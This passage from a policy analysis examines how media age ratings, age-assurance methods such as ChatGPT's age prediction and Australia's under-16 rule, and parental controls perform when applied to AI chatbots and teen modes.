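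The same thing can happen with chatbots, because most replies break no rule. Suppose a classifier and a human reviewer each flag 100 of the same 10,000 replies and agree on 9,900. A company could truthfully advertise 99 percent agreement, but kappa would be only 0.49, and the classifier would have missed half the replies that the reviewer flagged.

Kappa can't show which rater is right, and two raters with the same blind spot will get a high kappa. Kappa also depends on how common the problem is, so a company should publish the counts along with it.

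### When parents and raters disagree

Even a consistent rater can apply a standard that parents don't share. Walsh and Gentile tested this with 276 films, 253 television programs and 166 games from 1997 to 1999. They trained 55 adults, mostly parents and grandparents, for five hours. At least five of them judged each work independently, without knowing that the researchers would compare their scores with the industry's ratings. The researchers turned the average scores into a green, yellow or red light for each age group.

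| Industry rating | Age group | Green: suitable (%) | Yellow: caution (%) | Red: unsuitable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG films | 8–12 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| TV-PG programs | 8–12 | 23 | 39 | 38 |
| PG-13 films | 13–17 | 60 | 32 | 8 |
| T games | 13–17 | 43 | 39 | 18 |
| TV-14 programs | 13–17 | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| R films | 13–17 | 5 | 19 | 76 |
| M games | 13–17 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The panels were stricter than the industry, especially about television. They gave a red light to 38 percent of the television programs but only 8 percent of the films, so a parent who assumed that TV-PG meant the same as PG at the cinema would have been badly misled.

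The study probably overstates the raters' errors, though, because it counted the PG-13 rating as valid only if every such film got a green light for the whole group aged 13 to 17. The rating means only that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. A panel could reasonably give a yellow light to a film that suits a 16-year-old but might upset a 13-year-old.

The panel wasn't typical of parents either. Of the 55 members, 42 were women and 35 had studied child development or worked with children. Walsh and Gentile respond that 87 percent of parents in a separate survey of 600 households agreed with the panel's ratings. But those parents were evaluating existing ratings, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen their own. The researchers' institute also published the panel's ratings as an alternative to the industry's.

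More recent research on gun violence supports this. Researchers showed 610 parents four 90-second clips of gun violence from popular films, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents Say Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Appropriate for Teens* reports that parents thought films like these suited children from 15 when the violence seemed justified, such as in self-defense, and from 16 when it didn't. The researchers suggested that parents may want a PG-15 rating. Film raters might reply that they judge the whole film, and that a 90-second clip of shooting will look worse without the story around it.

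Surveys of parents give very different results depending on the question. In a study led by Gentile, only 5 to 6 percent of parents called the film, television and game ratings always accurate, according to Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study*. In a 2007 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, 52 percent said most television shows had accurate ratings and 39 percent said most did not, the Congressional Research Service reported. The Motion Picture Association says more than 90 percent of parents find that film ratings help them choose. These figures are compatible, because a parent can find a rating useful and still think it is sometimes wrong.

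A rating that predicts what most parents would decide can save them time even if a large minority would decide otherwise. Gentile therefore went too far when he argued that if parents disagree about the age at which content becomes acceptable, all age ratings must be invalid, and called his results "a stake through the heart of age-based ratings". The disagreement is still a good reason to say what a work contains as well as giving an age, and to let parents adjust a chatbot's settings.

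### Standards that change over time

A PG-13 rating may not mean the same thing now as it did in 1990. Thompson and Fumie Yokota looked for such a shift in 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003, comparing the official ratings with content scores from two independent review services, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!. The Harvard Crimson reported that violence and sex had increased in PG films, sex and profanity had increased in R-rated films, and all three had increased in PG-13 films. According to the Harvard Gazette (2004), Thompson called this "ratings creep" and said that films contained significantly more such material than films with the same rating a decade earlier.

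Jack Valenti, who created the film ratings in 1968, called the study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards stay the same from decade to decade. His objection has some merit, since raters are supposed to predict what today's parents think. If parents have relaxed about swearing, raters who still applied the 1992 standard would be doing their job badly.

One popular example of ratings creep also shows how hard it is to compare films by counting objectionable material. News reports claimed that the G-rated sequel to *The Santa Clause* contained more of it than the PG-rated original. A critic pointed out in the National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* that the original had the more risqué jokes and a story about divorce that might trouble children more than anything in the sequel.

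The best-known evidence of ratings creep is a 2013 study of gun violence in films by Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues. They drew 945 films from the 30 most successful of each year from 1950 to 2012. They counted scenes in which someone used a hand-held weapon that fires bullets or energy beams, according to Newsday's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies tripled since 1985, study finds*. By 2012, the top PG-13 films had more gun violence than the top R-rated ones.

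The size of the increase is less certain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013) reported that gun violence in these films had more than tripled since 1985. The center's later announcement, *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films*, described the same increase as more than a doubling and reported that the trend had continued through 2015.

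The raters may have followed their written criteria throughout. *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015* quotes those criteria, which allow violence in a PG-13 film but "generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent violence". Under that wording, a film with two hours of bloodless shooting at aliens can be rated PG-13, and the researchers counted ray guns the same way as pistols. The films at the top of the box office also changed. If studios learned to make their biggest action films for a PG-13 audience, gun violence in that category would rise without any change in the raters' standards.

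For a parent, the effect is much the same. Someone who remembers PG-13 films from their own teens will underestimate how much shooting their child will see. Following public opinion has another weakness. Parents partly learn what is normal for a rating from the films that receive it, so if they get used to more violence, the raters can allow still more.

Raters can detect drift by judging old works again. The BBFC does this when distributors resubmit films, and its standards have sometimes tightened. In 2022 it raised *Watership Down* from U to PG, after the 1978 cartoon had frightened many children. A chatbot company could keep a fixed set of replies and have new reviewers judge them each year. If reviewers began to pass replies that earlier ones had rejected, the company would have to decide whether it wanted the looser standard and, if so, tell parents.

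### One work, several national ratings

Countries also disagree about which content matters most, so nobody can convert one country's ratings into another's by adding a year or two. The French comedy *Amélie* was rated R in the United States because of its sexual content, while German cinemas could admit 6-year-olds. American theaters could admit children of any age to *The Dark Knight*, a violent Batman film rated PG-13, but German cinemas had to turn away anyone under 16.

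Neither Germany nor the United States made an error. A rater who tried to satisfy both countries would have to be stricter about sex than most Germans want and about violence than most Americans want.

App developers who use the International Age Rating Coalition's system, as those on Google Play do, describe an app once in a questionnaire. The system then applies each region's rules to those answers to produce a rating for that region, so any difference in age comes from the standards. A chatbot company could similarly classify a reply once, for example as mild sexual content, and then apply each region's rule on whether a 14-year-old may see it. Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* argues that even regional rules wouldn't be flexible enough, because families in the same place differ, and calls for defaults that parents and users can change.

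### What the FCC found about television

The FCC has examined television ratings several times without measuring how often they are wrong. In 2007 it concluded that the ratings had limited success in protecting children from violent programs. In 2019 Congress gave the agency 90 days to report on whether ratings matched what viewers saw. Its staff said they couldn't reach a definitive conclusion in that time, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *FCC Can't Say if TV Content Ratings Are Accurate*.

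The report found that the industry's monitoring board was hard to reach and hadn't even had a working telephone for complaints. It also covered some questionable ratings. The Washington Times (2019) reported that a reality show about naked blind dates had a rating that allowed 14-year-olds to watch, and that a revival of *The Muppets* with sexual innuendo and drug references was rated TV-PG.

The board now runs random checks, as the agency suggested. Every quarter, four groups, each with a member from a public interest organization, pick programs at random from several time slots and services, according to the Motion Picture Association, NAB and NCTA's *Joint Comments* (2026). The trade bodies cite the low number of rating changes, about two a year, as evidence of consistency, but they don't say how many programs the groups check. Two changes a year would mean an error rate of about 1 percent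 if each group checked ten programs a quarter, but about 12 percent if each checked only one. EPPC, the conservative think tank, called the board's account of the checks vague.

Complaints can't fill that gap, because nearly all of the 170 messages the board received in the year to September 2025 were about something other than ratings (TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board, 2026).

In April 2026 the FCC asked whether streaming services rate the same programs more loosely than broadcasters do, and whether networks treat violence and strong language alike. Independent raters could test both questions. But the public argument has mostly been about gender identity themes, and the FCC's chairman continued it in a September letter to House Democrats (Hearn, 2026, *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content*). Studies of rating accuracy can't settle that dispute,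 because the two sides disagree about whether parents need a warning about such themes.

Even an accurate label fails if parents misread it. In the Kaiser survey, only 28 percent of parents with children aged 2 to 6 knew that TV-Y7 meant a show was for children 7 and older, and 13 percent thought it meant the opposite. Only 12 percent knew that FV stood for fantasy violence, while 8 percent thought it meant "family viewing". In the industry's own 2024 survey, 91 percent of parents said they understood the ratings. Parents may have learned a lot in the 17 years between the surveys, but saying you understand a label is much easier than correctly saying what it means.

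### Meta's use of the PG-13 label

On October 14, 2025, Meta announced that its settings for teenagers on Instagram would be "guided by" the PG-13 film rating. It also said that its AI, including the characters users can chat with, shouldn't give teenagers replies that would feel out of place in a PG-13 film.

The Motion Picture Association objected the same day. Two weeks later it demanded in a letter that Meta "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the ratings (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*). The association argued that a PG-13 rating comes from a panel of parents who watch the entire film, whereas Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated filters. Meta replied that it knew social media differed from films and had never meant to suggest that the association rated Instagram posts.

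In December Meta changed its wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the association settled on March 31, 2026. Meta agreed to substantially reduce its references to PG-13 from April 15 and to add a disclaimer that the association isn't rating or endorsing anything on Instagram, and that Meta's moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board". Meta kept the filters, which it said it had checked against film criteria and parents' feedback.

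The association was right that its label stands for a procedure as well as a standard. Someone has watched every scene, and a distributor who disagrees with the rating can appeal. Parents who saw "PG-13" on Instagram could have overestimated how much human review was involved, although Techdirt doubts that anyone believed a panel of parents was rating influencers' videos.

Meta also had a reasonable case. Parents already know roughly what PG-13 means, and a company can borrow the criteria without copying the panel. Automation alone doesn't make a filter inaccurate. Meta could have given the same thousand posts to its filter and to a panel of parents, then published the kappa and the posts they disagreed on. Neither side seems to have offered such evidence, so the dispute led to new wording without showing how well the filter works.

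The film standard is a poor fit for AI characters, even if a filter applies it perfectly. A PG-13 film can show a man telling a woman that he can't live without her. If a chatbot says the same thing to a lonely 14-year-old, it is encouraging a child to depend on it. OpenAI's rules for teenagers ban this kind of romantic language, however mild. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

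### The notice that online interactions are unrated

The ESRB has long labeled what it can't review. Online games have carried the notice "Online Interactions Not Rated by the ESRB", which warns that the rating doesn't cover players' chat or material they create. The newer "Users Interact" notice gives a similar warning. For a game, this is honest and fairly informative. The board has rated the story, the fighting and the scripted dialogue, and parents know that strangers may add something worse.

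On a chatbot, the same notice would exempt nearly the whole product. The rating would cover the logo, the menus and perhaps some suggested questions, but not the conversation, which is the only part most parents would ask about.

The reason for the exemption doesn't apply to chatbots either. A game publisher doesn't write what players say to each other and has limited control over it. A chatbot company trains the model that writes the replies, and the company decides which replies to block. The chatbot's replies are more like a game's scripted dialogue than a stranger's chat, even though nobody has read them in advance.

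Television networks come closer to a solution, because they rate each episode separately. Their staff follow a program from concept to final cut and assign the rating only when the episode is ready to air. A chatbot keeps producing new replies after it is labeled, so a label can't honestly describe everything it will say. Game raters already have a mild form of this problem, since a patch or a player's modification can change a game after its release. A chatbot's label could describe what the company forbids the model to do with teenagers, such as romantic role-play, and how often the model broke those rules in independent tests. The label should also give the date and the version tested.

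### How app stores rate chatbots

Most parents who look for a chatbot's age rating will find it in an app store. The age comes from the developer's answers to a questionnaire, and no panel looks at the app first. This is an important difference from movie ratings, although *TV Ratings*, a guide for parents on the HealthyChildren website, says the ESRB's ratings for games and apps "are like movie ratings".

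Apple uses its own questionnaire, in which developers report how often an app shows material such as violence or sexual content. In 2025 it told them to include AI assistants and chatbots in their answers. That closed an obvious loophole, but frequency is hard to report for a chatbot because it depends on the user. One teenager may use it for algebra every day and never see anything sexual, while another uses it mostly for sexual content. The developer could report the average across all users, which would hide the second teenager's experience, or report what a determined user can get, which would push almost any general chatbot toward an adult rating.

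Age ratings for AI apps have conflicted with one another and with the companies' own rules. Before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, Apple's store listed it for ages 17 and up, Google Play rated it Teen, and the company's terms allowed 13-year-olds in the United States. A parent who limited a child's phone to apps rated for 13-year-olds would have blocked Character.AI on an iPhone but allowed it on an Android phone.

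A rating can also become outdated when the product changes. In July 2025 xAI added an animated companion to its Grok app that flirted with users and would strip to its underwear. Apple's store still listed the app for ages 12 and up.

PEGI can replace the age rating with a notice recommending parental guidance for apps with broad and unpredictable content, such as social networks. The notice avoids false precision, but parents can't use it to tell a homework helper from a sexual companion, and it doesn't give phones that block apps by age a number to use.

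Better questionnaires would remove some of these conflicts, but an app would still have one rating while the chatbot inside it may have two modes. If the store rates the teen mode, a 13+ label is misleading for any child the service treats as an adult. If the store rates the adult mode, an 18+ label blocks teenagers from a version designed for them, and the company can't lower the rating by making that version safer. Stores could show both ratings, "13+ in teen mode, 18+ otherwise", but the lower one would be accurate only if the chatbot reliably recognized which users were teenagers.

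## Finding out how old the user is

A cinema clerk can ask for identification from a customer who looks too young. A chatbot company usually can't see its users and may know only the birthdates they typed when they signed up. A teen mode, whether voluntary or required by law, protects only the minors the company identifies.

Age assurance covers all methods of establishing a user's age. A check's miss rate is the share of minors it treats as adults, and its false alarm rate is the share of adults it treats as minors.

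### Typed birthdates and identity documents

Asking users to type a birthdate takes almost no data and excludes nobody, but it identifies only the minors who tell the truth. Australia's regulator, eSafety, asked eight large services, including YouTube, TikTok and Discord, about the first seven months of 2024. Many required nothing more than a birthdate at sign-up, according to a release carried by Medianet (2025). In research that Ofcom published in 2022, about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that listed them as an adult, which suggests that this method works badly. The error also lasts, because a child who joins at 12 with a birthdate two years too early will count as an adult at 16.

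Identity documents are far more reliable. The user photographs a passport or driver's license, and the service or a contractor reads the date of birth and often compares the photo on it with a live selfie. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) rate this method's assurance as high because it relies on official records, but they give no error rate. The date is rarely wrong, so most of the risk is that the user presents someone else's document.

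A document also gives the checker much more than an age, including a name and a photo. People without a suitable document can't pass the check, and many of them are young. In Germany, for example, the law requires people to have one only from the age of 16. Lacking a document matters less for a teen mode than for a ban, since a 15-year-old without one stays in teen mode anyway. But an 18-year-old without one stays there too, and many 16-year-olds couldn't use a feature that opened at 16.

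A bank or phone company that already knows a customer's age can confirm it, so the chatbot company never sees an identity document. But the bank or phone company may learn which services its customers use, and it may pass on a full birthdate when an age range would be enough.

### Estimates from faces and behavior

Facial age estimation measures how old someone looks. NIST, the American standards agency, tested it in 2024. Lueks and colleagues report that the best algorithms were wrong about teenagers' ages by three to five years on average, and that every algorithm placed fewer than 35 percent of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age.

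Suppose the software's estimates are off by three years on average and the errors follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of about 3.8 years. With the pass mark at 18, the software would pass about 40 percent of 17-year-olds and 9 percent of 13-year-olds. A service can raise the pass mark to 25, much as British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification before selling them alcohol. Only 2 percent of 17-year-olds and 3 percent of 18-year-olds would then pass. Young adults who didn't pass would need to show a document, so the software would spare few 18-year-olds that step.

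The user must supply an image of their face but no name, which supporters call privacy-friendly. Lueks and colleagues disagree, because biometric data is highly sensitive and outsiders usually can't verify what the software does with it. Accuracy can also vary with gender, skin color and facial differences, so the same pass mark may wrongly reject some groups of adults more often than others.

Software can also estimate age from how someone uses an account. This requires no document or camera, but the company has to analyze the activity of all its users, most of whom are adults. The method works poorly for new accounts and for people whose habits are unusual for their age. Some social media platforms used models that took months to flag an account with confidence, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their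 minimum age requirements* reported that Ofcom also has doubts about the method.

### Signals from the device

An age signal from a phone or app store, like the one California requires, gives an app very little data about the user, who doesn't have to repeat the check for every service. But the signal is only as accurate as the information it's based on, which may be a typed birthdate. No general error rate seems to be public. A child who borrows a parent's tablet looks like an adult to the app, and a web browser may send no signal at all.

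Apple already offers such a signal, and eSafety found that some social media platforms used it while others had declined or were still deciding. Some of the platforms not using it had argued for years that app stores should do more to check age.

eSafety recommends combining methods in what it calls a waterfall. A service starts with the least demanding check and asks for stronger evidence only when it has reason to doubt the result. Most adults would then never need to show a passport, while an account with conflicting signals would face a bank or document check.

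### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The software looks at how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

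ChatGPT's age prediction can override a typed birthdate. When the software lacks information or the prediction is uncertain, the account gets the teen version. A prediction can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be switched to the teen version. ChatGPT then emails them and shows a prompt to verify their age. They can ignore both and keep using the teen version.

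An adult who wants to appeal goes through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a birthdate or an age estimate. Once Persona has verified an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Where verification is available, adults can therefore stop OpenAI from analyzing their habits to predict their age, but only by giving Persona a selfie or identity document.

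Some adults whom the software put in teen mode found this insulting as well as inconvenient. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adult subscribers and suggested that new accounts, late-night use or questions on teenage subjects might cause the mistake. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one Reddit user wrote. Such complaints show that the software misclassifies some adults, but not how often, since adults it classifies correctly have no reason to post about it.

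In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times made the opposite error, classifying minors as adults, in about 12 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. The software may have improved since then, but no newer figure appears to be public, and OpenAI hasn't given outsiders the data they would need to check.

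A 12 percent miss rate is close to the 13 percent of teenagers who managed to buy an M-rated game in the FTC's last undercover survey. But a clerk's mistake leads to one sale, while a minor misclassified as an adult can get the adult version in every conversation until the prediction changes.

The error was especially awkward because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in October 2025. In January, OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the feature. They expected minors to find a way in and feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September it still had no launch date, according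 to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI also said it wanted to concentrate on other products, so the miss rate was only one of several reasons for the delay. Still, mistakes in age checks limit what a company can safely offer adults. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult loses some protection if the adult version is only a little franker than the teen one, and much more if it includes erotica.

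### The trade-off among 1,000 users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, which is roughly the proportion on ChatGPT. Its age check mistakes 12 percent of the minors for adults. OpenAI hasn't published how often its check mistakes adults for minors, so assume it does so for 5 percent of adults.

The check puts 12 minors in the adult version and 88 in the teen version. It also puts 5 percent of the 900 adults, or 45 people, in the teen version. About a third of the teen version's 133 users are therefore adults. Even a 5 percent false alarm rate produces this many mistakes because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

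On a different service, such as a homework app, 300 of every 1,000 users might be minors. The same error rates would then put 264 minors and 35 adults in teen mode, so adults would make up only 12 percent of the users in that mode.

The company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose the software scores each account by how much it resembles a minor's, and the scores of minors and adults follow bell curves of equal width. Error rates of 12 and 5 percent then mean that the centers of the curves are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. Increasing that distance would require better software or more data, but the company can choose the score at which an account goes into teen mode.

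| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Minors in the adult version | Adults in the teen version | Adults as a share of teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much looser | 31% | 1% | 31 | 9 | 12% |
| Looser | 22% | 2% | 22 | 18 | 19% |
| Starting point | 12% | 5% | 12 | 45 | 34% |
| Stricter | 5% | 12% | 5 | 108 | 53% |
| Much stricter | 2% | 22% | 2 | 200 | 67% |

As the threshold gets stricter, teen mode takes in more adults for each additional minor. Moving from the starting point to the stricter threshold adds 7 minors and 63 adults, or 9 adults for each minor. The next step adds 3 minors and 92 adults, or about 31 adults for each minor.

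Whether that is worth it depends on what teen mode takes away. If it only removes erotic role-play and adds reminders to take breaks, most adults will barely notice, and a strict threshold makes sense. If it blocks discussion of a novel's violent scenes or gives a 50-year-old patient health advice meant for teenagers, wrongly placing 200 adults in it is a serious problem. Some of them will switch to a chatbot with weaker checks.

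An appeal can move adults out of teen mode if they were placed there by mistake, but it also gives minors another chance to be misclassified as adults. Suppose 30 of the 45 misclassified adults appeal successfully. If 20 of the 88 minors in teen mode also try the selfie check and half of them pass, the number of minors in the adult version rises from 12 to 22.

A pass rate of one half is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) reports a commercial survey about Australia's rule keeping under-16s off social media. In that survey, 31 percent of children had been through a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. ChatGPT's cutoff is 18, so its error rate may differ. The risk of minors passing is still a reason to require stronger evidence from someone appealing whose account already looks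 like a minor's than from an ordinary new user.

### Australia's trial and its under-16 rule

Before the rule took effect, the Australian government paid for a trial of age assurance technology. It covered document checks, biometric estimates and inference from online activity. Information Age reported that document checks were among the most effective methods, but that Australian law doesn't let social media platforms rely on them alone. According to eSafety, the trial also found that facial estimation worked well for people far above or below an age limit, though it makes more errors near 16.

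Since December 10, 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. By mid-December, they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. We can't tell from this figure how many children left, because many had several accounts, some of them unused.

eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and their parents to find out. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on at least one of the platforms fell from 52.4 percent before the rule to 42.1 percent three months later. The share who used the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, according to eSafety.

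An earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents had suggested a larger drop in account ownership, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. The two surveys covered slightly different ages, but parents may also have missed some of their children's accounts. In the longer study, the share of parents who didn't know their child used social media rose from about a quarter to a third. Some parents may have assumed the new rule had stopped their children from using it.

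In eSafety's *Early days, early insights*, the most common reason children gave for keeping an account was that the platform hadn't checked their age. About half of those with accounts gave this reason. Others had an account that listed them as 16 or older, or had passed an age check by mistake. Only small proportions reported using a workaround.

Asking users their age is also less effective online than it was in American game shops, where clerks who asked a teenager's age nearly always refused the sale. Estimating age from a face can give the wrong answer.

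Some platforms made this worse by inviting users who had already said they were 14 or 15 to take a facial check in case they had entered the wrong age. eSafety thought it was obvious that many would try, and that the platforms should have known many would pass. Parents sometimes had trouble reporting underage accounts too. At least one platform asked for a lawyer's letter proving that the person reporting was the child's parent.

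Wrongly blocking people aged 16 or older seems to have been less common. eSafety received some complaints about it but found no widespread problem. That is encouraging, though platforms that leave most young users unchecked will also block few older ones by mistake.

At the end of July 2026, eSafety was still investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The maximum fine was A$49.5 million, and the government planned to double it, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Three months of data can't show whether the rule will work in the long run, especially when many platforms had yet to apply it fully.

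A chatbot's teen mode may meet less resistance, because a 15-year-old can keep using the product even when the software correctly identifies their age. But a company that relies on typed birthdates for most users will repeat the most common failure in Australia.

### UK age checks since July 2025

Britain began requiring "highly effective" age checks on July 25, 2025. The ten most popular pornography sites adopted them, and Ofcom fined one operator, AVS, £1 million, according to Slaughter and May. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported that visits to popular pornography sites from the UK immediately fell sharply. The fall doesn't show how many children stopped visiting, since adults who disliked the checks may also have left or moved to sites without them.

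Thirty-two services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026). The sample consisted of pornography, dating and social media services (Miah and Littlewood, *Online Safety*, 2026), so it is weak evidence about chatbots. The figures also don't measure how many checks gave the right answer.

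Surveys of children show slower progress. The share of children aged 8 to 17 who had been asked to prove their age on popular services rose from 41 to 51 percent, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that, among children asked to verify their age, the share who faced a highly effective check rose from 25 percent in July 2025 to 43 percent in January 2026, so more than half still faced weaker checks.

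Only 5 percent of the children said they had bypassed a check, and 16 percent thought they could. Children may underreport this, and some had never met a check they wanted to bypass. Ofcom still found children exposed to harmful material on social media and pornography sites with no checks. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) praised the scale of the change but concluded that "the job is not done".

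### What age checks cost in privacy

An online age check usually creates a file that exists for at least a while and can leak, whereas a cinema clerk who glances at a driver's license keeps no copy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer support contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. Lueks and colleagues cite another large leak of identity data as an example of the same risk.

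Prompt deletion reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. A contractor that checked 100,000 people a day and kept each file for seven days could still hold 700,000 people's files at once. Some companies may also keep more than they need. The Australian trial found that some providers were building tools that could later retrace how a person had proved their age, because they were unsure what regulators would want.

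*AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) argues that smaller chatbot companies have weaker reasons to protect data from age checks than OpenAI, which regulators and journalists watch closely. It notes that Character.AI's policy at the time allowed the company to share user data with advertising partners. A law requiring every chatbot company to check ages could therefore give some of them valuable new data and a motive to use it.

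People tend to be more willing to support age checks than to undergo them. In surveys that Lueks and colleagues cite, 78 percent of British adults agreed in 2023 that pornography sites should check age, but only 37 percent in 2025 were willing to prove their own age to use social media. In a 2024 Australian study, about two-thirds were comfortable showing an official identity card, while 38 percent were comfortable with a face scan or voice print. This is a problem for companies that treat a selfie as the less intrusive option.

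Privacy matters especially for a chatbot because people tell it things they wouldn't post on social media. A user who has just uploaded a passport to prove their age may hesitate to ask about depression or an abortion, even if the company keeps the passport separate from the conversations.

A digital token could avoid much of this. A bank or government agency checks someone's age once and sends their phone a proof that they are over 18. The chatbot company can confirm that the proof is genuine without learning the user's name, and a well-designed system also prevents the issuer from seeing where the person uses it. Participants in an Australian study rated tokens the most comfortable method. A service would still need another way to check the age of adults who lack the documents or phone required to get a token.

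### Which harms a leaky check reduces

A check that misses 12 percent of minors can still do a lot of good, especially against harms that children come across without looking, such as a sexual reply to an innocent question or a notification that draws them back at midnight. If those harms affect all minors equally and teen mode prevents them completely, the check reduces them by 88 percent. Real teen modes are less reliable, so the reduction will be smaller, but it could still help millions of children.

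The benefit is smaller where children seek out the material, because determined users get around every kind of age check. The minors in the adult version will therefore disproportionately be those who most want what teen mode blocks. If the 12 percent of minors whom the check misses account for 40 percent of the sexual role-play that minors would have without teen mode, even a perfect teen mode prevents only 60 percent of it.

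Rare but catastrophic harms need protections that don't depend on age. Suppose 1 in 100,000 minors wrongly placed in the adult version has an exchange each week that puts their life in danger. With 12 million such minors, that would still mean 120 exchanges a week. A company should therefore withhold suicide instructions from everyone and respond to signs of a crisis in both versions.

An age check also can't protect children from what other people make. A 17-year-old who passes as an adult might use an image generator to create a sexual picture of a classmate, who could be harmed without ever opening the app. A 30-year-old could do the same to a younger brother's classmate. Only a rule against making such pictures for users of any age addresses both cases.

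Finally, a check for users under 18 doesn't identify which of them are under 13. If ChatGPT's software recognizes a 9-year-old as a minor, it may still give the child a version designed for teenagers.

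## Giving parents controls and estimating how many will use them

Parents usually know how old their children are, so a control that a parent sets up doesn't depend on software estimating a user's age. But it protects a child only if the parent turns it on. Uptake, the share of eligible families who turn a control on, has often been low. The V-chip, a blocking device that American law has required in new televisions since 2000, shows at which steps families stop before using a control.

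### The V-chip

In mid-2001 the Kaiser Family Foundation surveyed 800 parents of children aged 2 to 17. According to KFF's *New V-Chip and TV Ratings Study Release* (2001), 40 percent owned a television with a V-chip, but only 17 percent of those owners used it, or 7 percent of all parents. CBS News' *V-Chip Still Not Taking Flight* reported that far more parents had used the ratings themselves, 56 percent for television and 84 percent for film. A parent can read a rating in a second, but programming the V-chip means entering a password and choosing which ratings to exclude.

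Many parents didn't know they had the chip. Among those who had bought a set since January 2000, 53 percent were unaware that it included one. Of the parents who did know, 36 percent had programmed it. Multiplying the share who owned a chip, the share of owners who knew about it and the share of those who programmed it gives the survey's final figure:

0.40 × 0.47 × 0.36 = 0.068, or about 7 percent

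If every owner had known about the chip and 36 percent of them had still programmed it, 14 percent of all parents would have used it. If every home had also had a chip, the figure would have been 36 percent. That estimate is probably optimistic, because parents who had never heard of the chip may have been less interested in blocking programs than those who had.

V-chip use later rose to 15 percent of all parents, or 42 percent of those who knew they had a chip, according to the Congressional Research Service. It dates both figures to Kaiser's 2007 survey but also gives the 42 percent for the 2004 survey, so the growth may have come by 2004. The two percentages imply that about 36 percent of parents knew they had a chip, up from 19 percent in 2001. Most of the increase in use therefore came from more parents knowing they had one. The share of those parents who used it rose by only six points,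 although 61 percent of users called it "very" useful.

### What company records show

Parental controls on social media usually require a parent to link an account to the child's. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision enabled, and only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had changed a setting, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. Together, those figures mean that fewer than 1 in 100 teenagers on Instagram had a parent who had changed a setting.

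Snapchat launched its parental control tool, Family Center, in August 2022, and both the parent and the teenager had to opt in (Michigan Public, 2022). About 18 months later, the chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave the first uptake figures in written answers to senators, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024). About 200,000 parents used Family Center, and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts. Perhaps the first number is so much lower because it left out parents who had stopped using the tool.

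According to the same answers, about 60 million people aged 13 to 17 used Snapchat worldwide on an average day in 2023, so about 0.7 percent had a linked parent. The share of all teenage account holders would be lower, since many don't open the app every day.

Discord's numbers were similar. NBC News' *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* (2024) reported 15,500 linked children's accounts and about 2.7 million American users under 18 each month. That is about 0.6 percent, or less if some of the linked accounts belonged to children in other countries. Discord had introduced the tool less than a year earlier. Meta and TikTok gave the senators no detailed figures.

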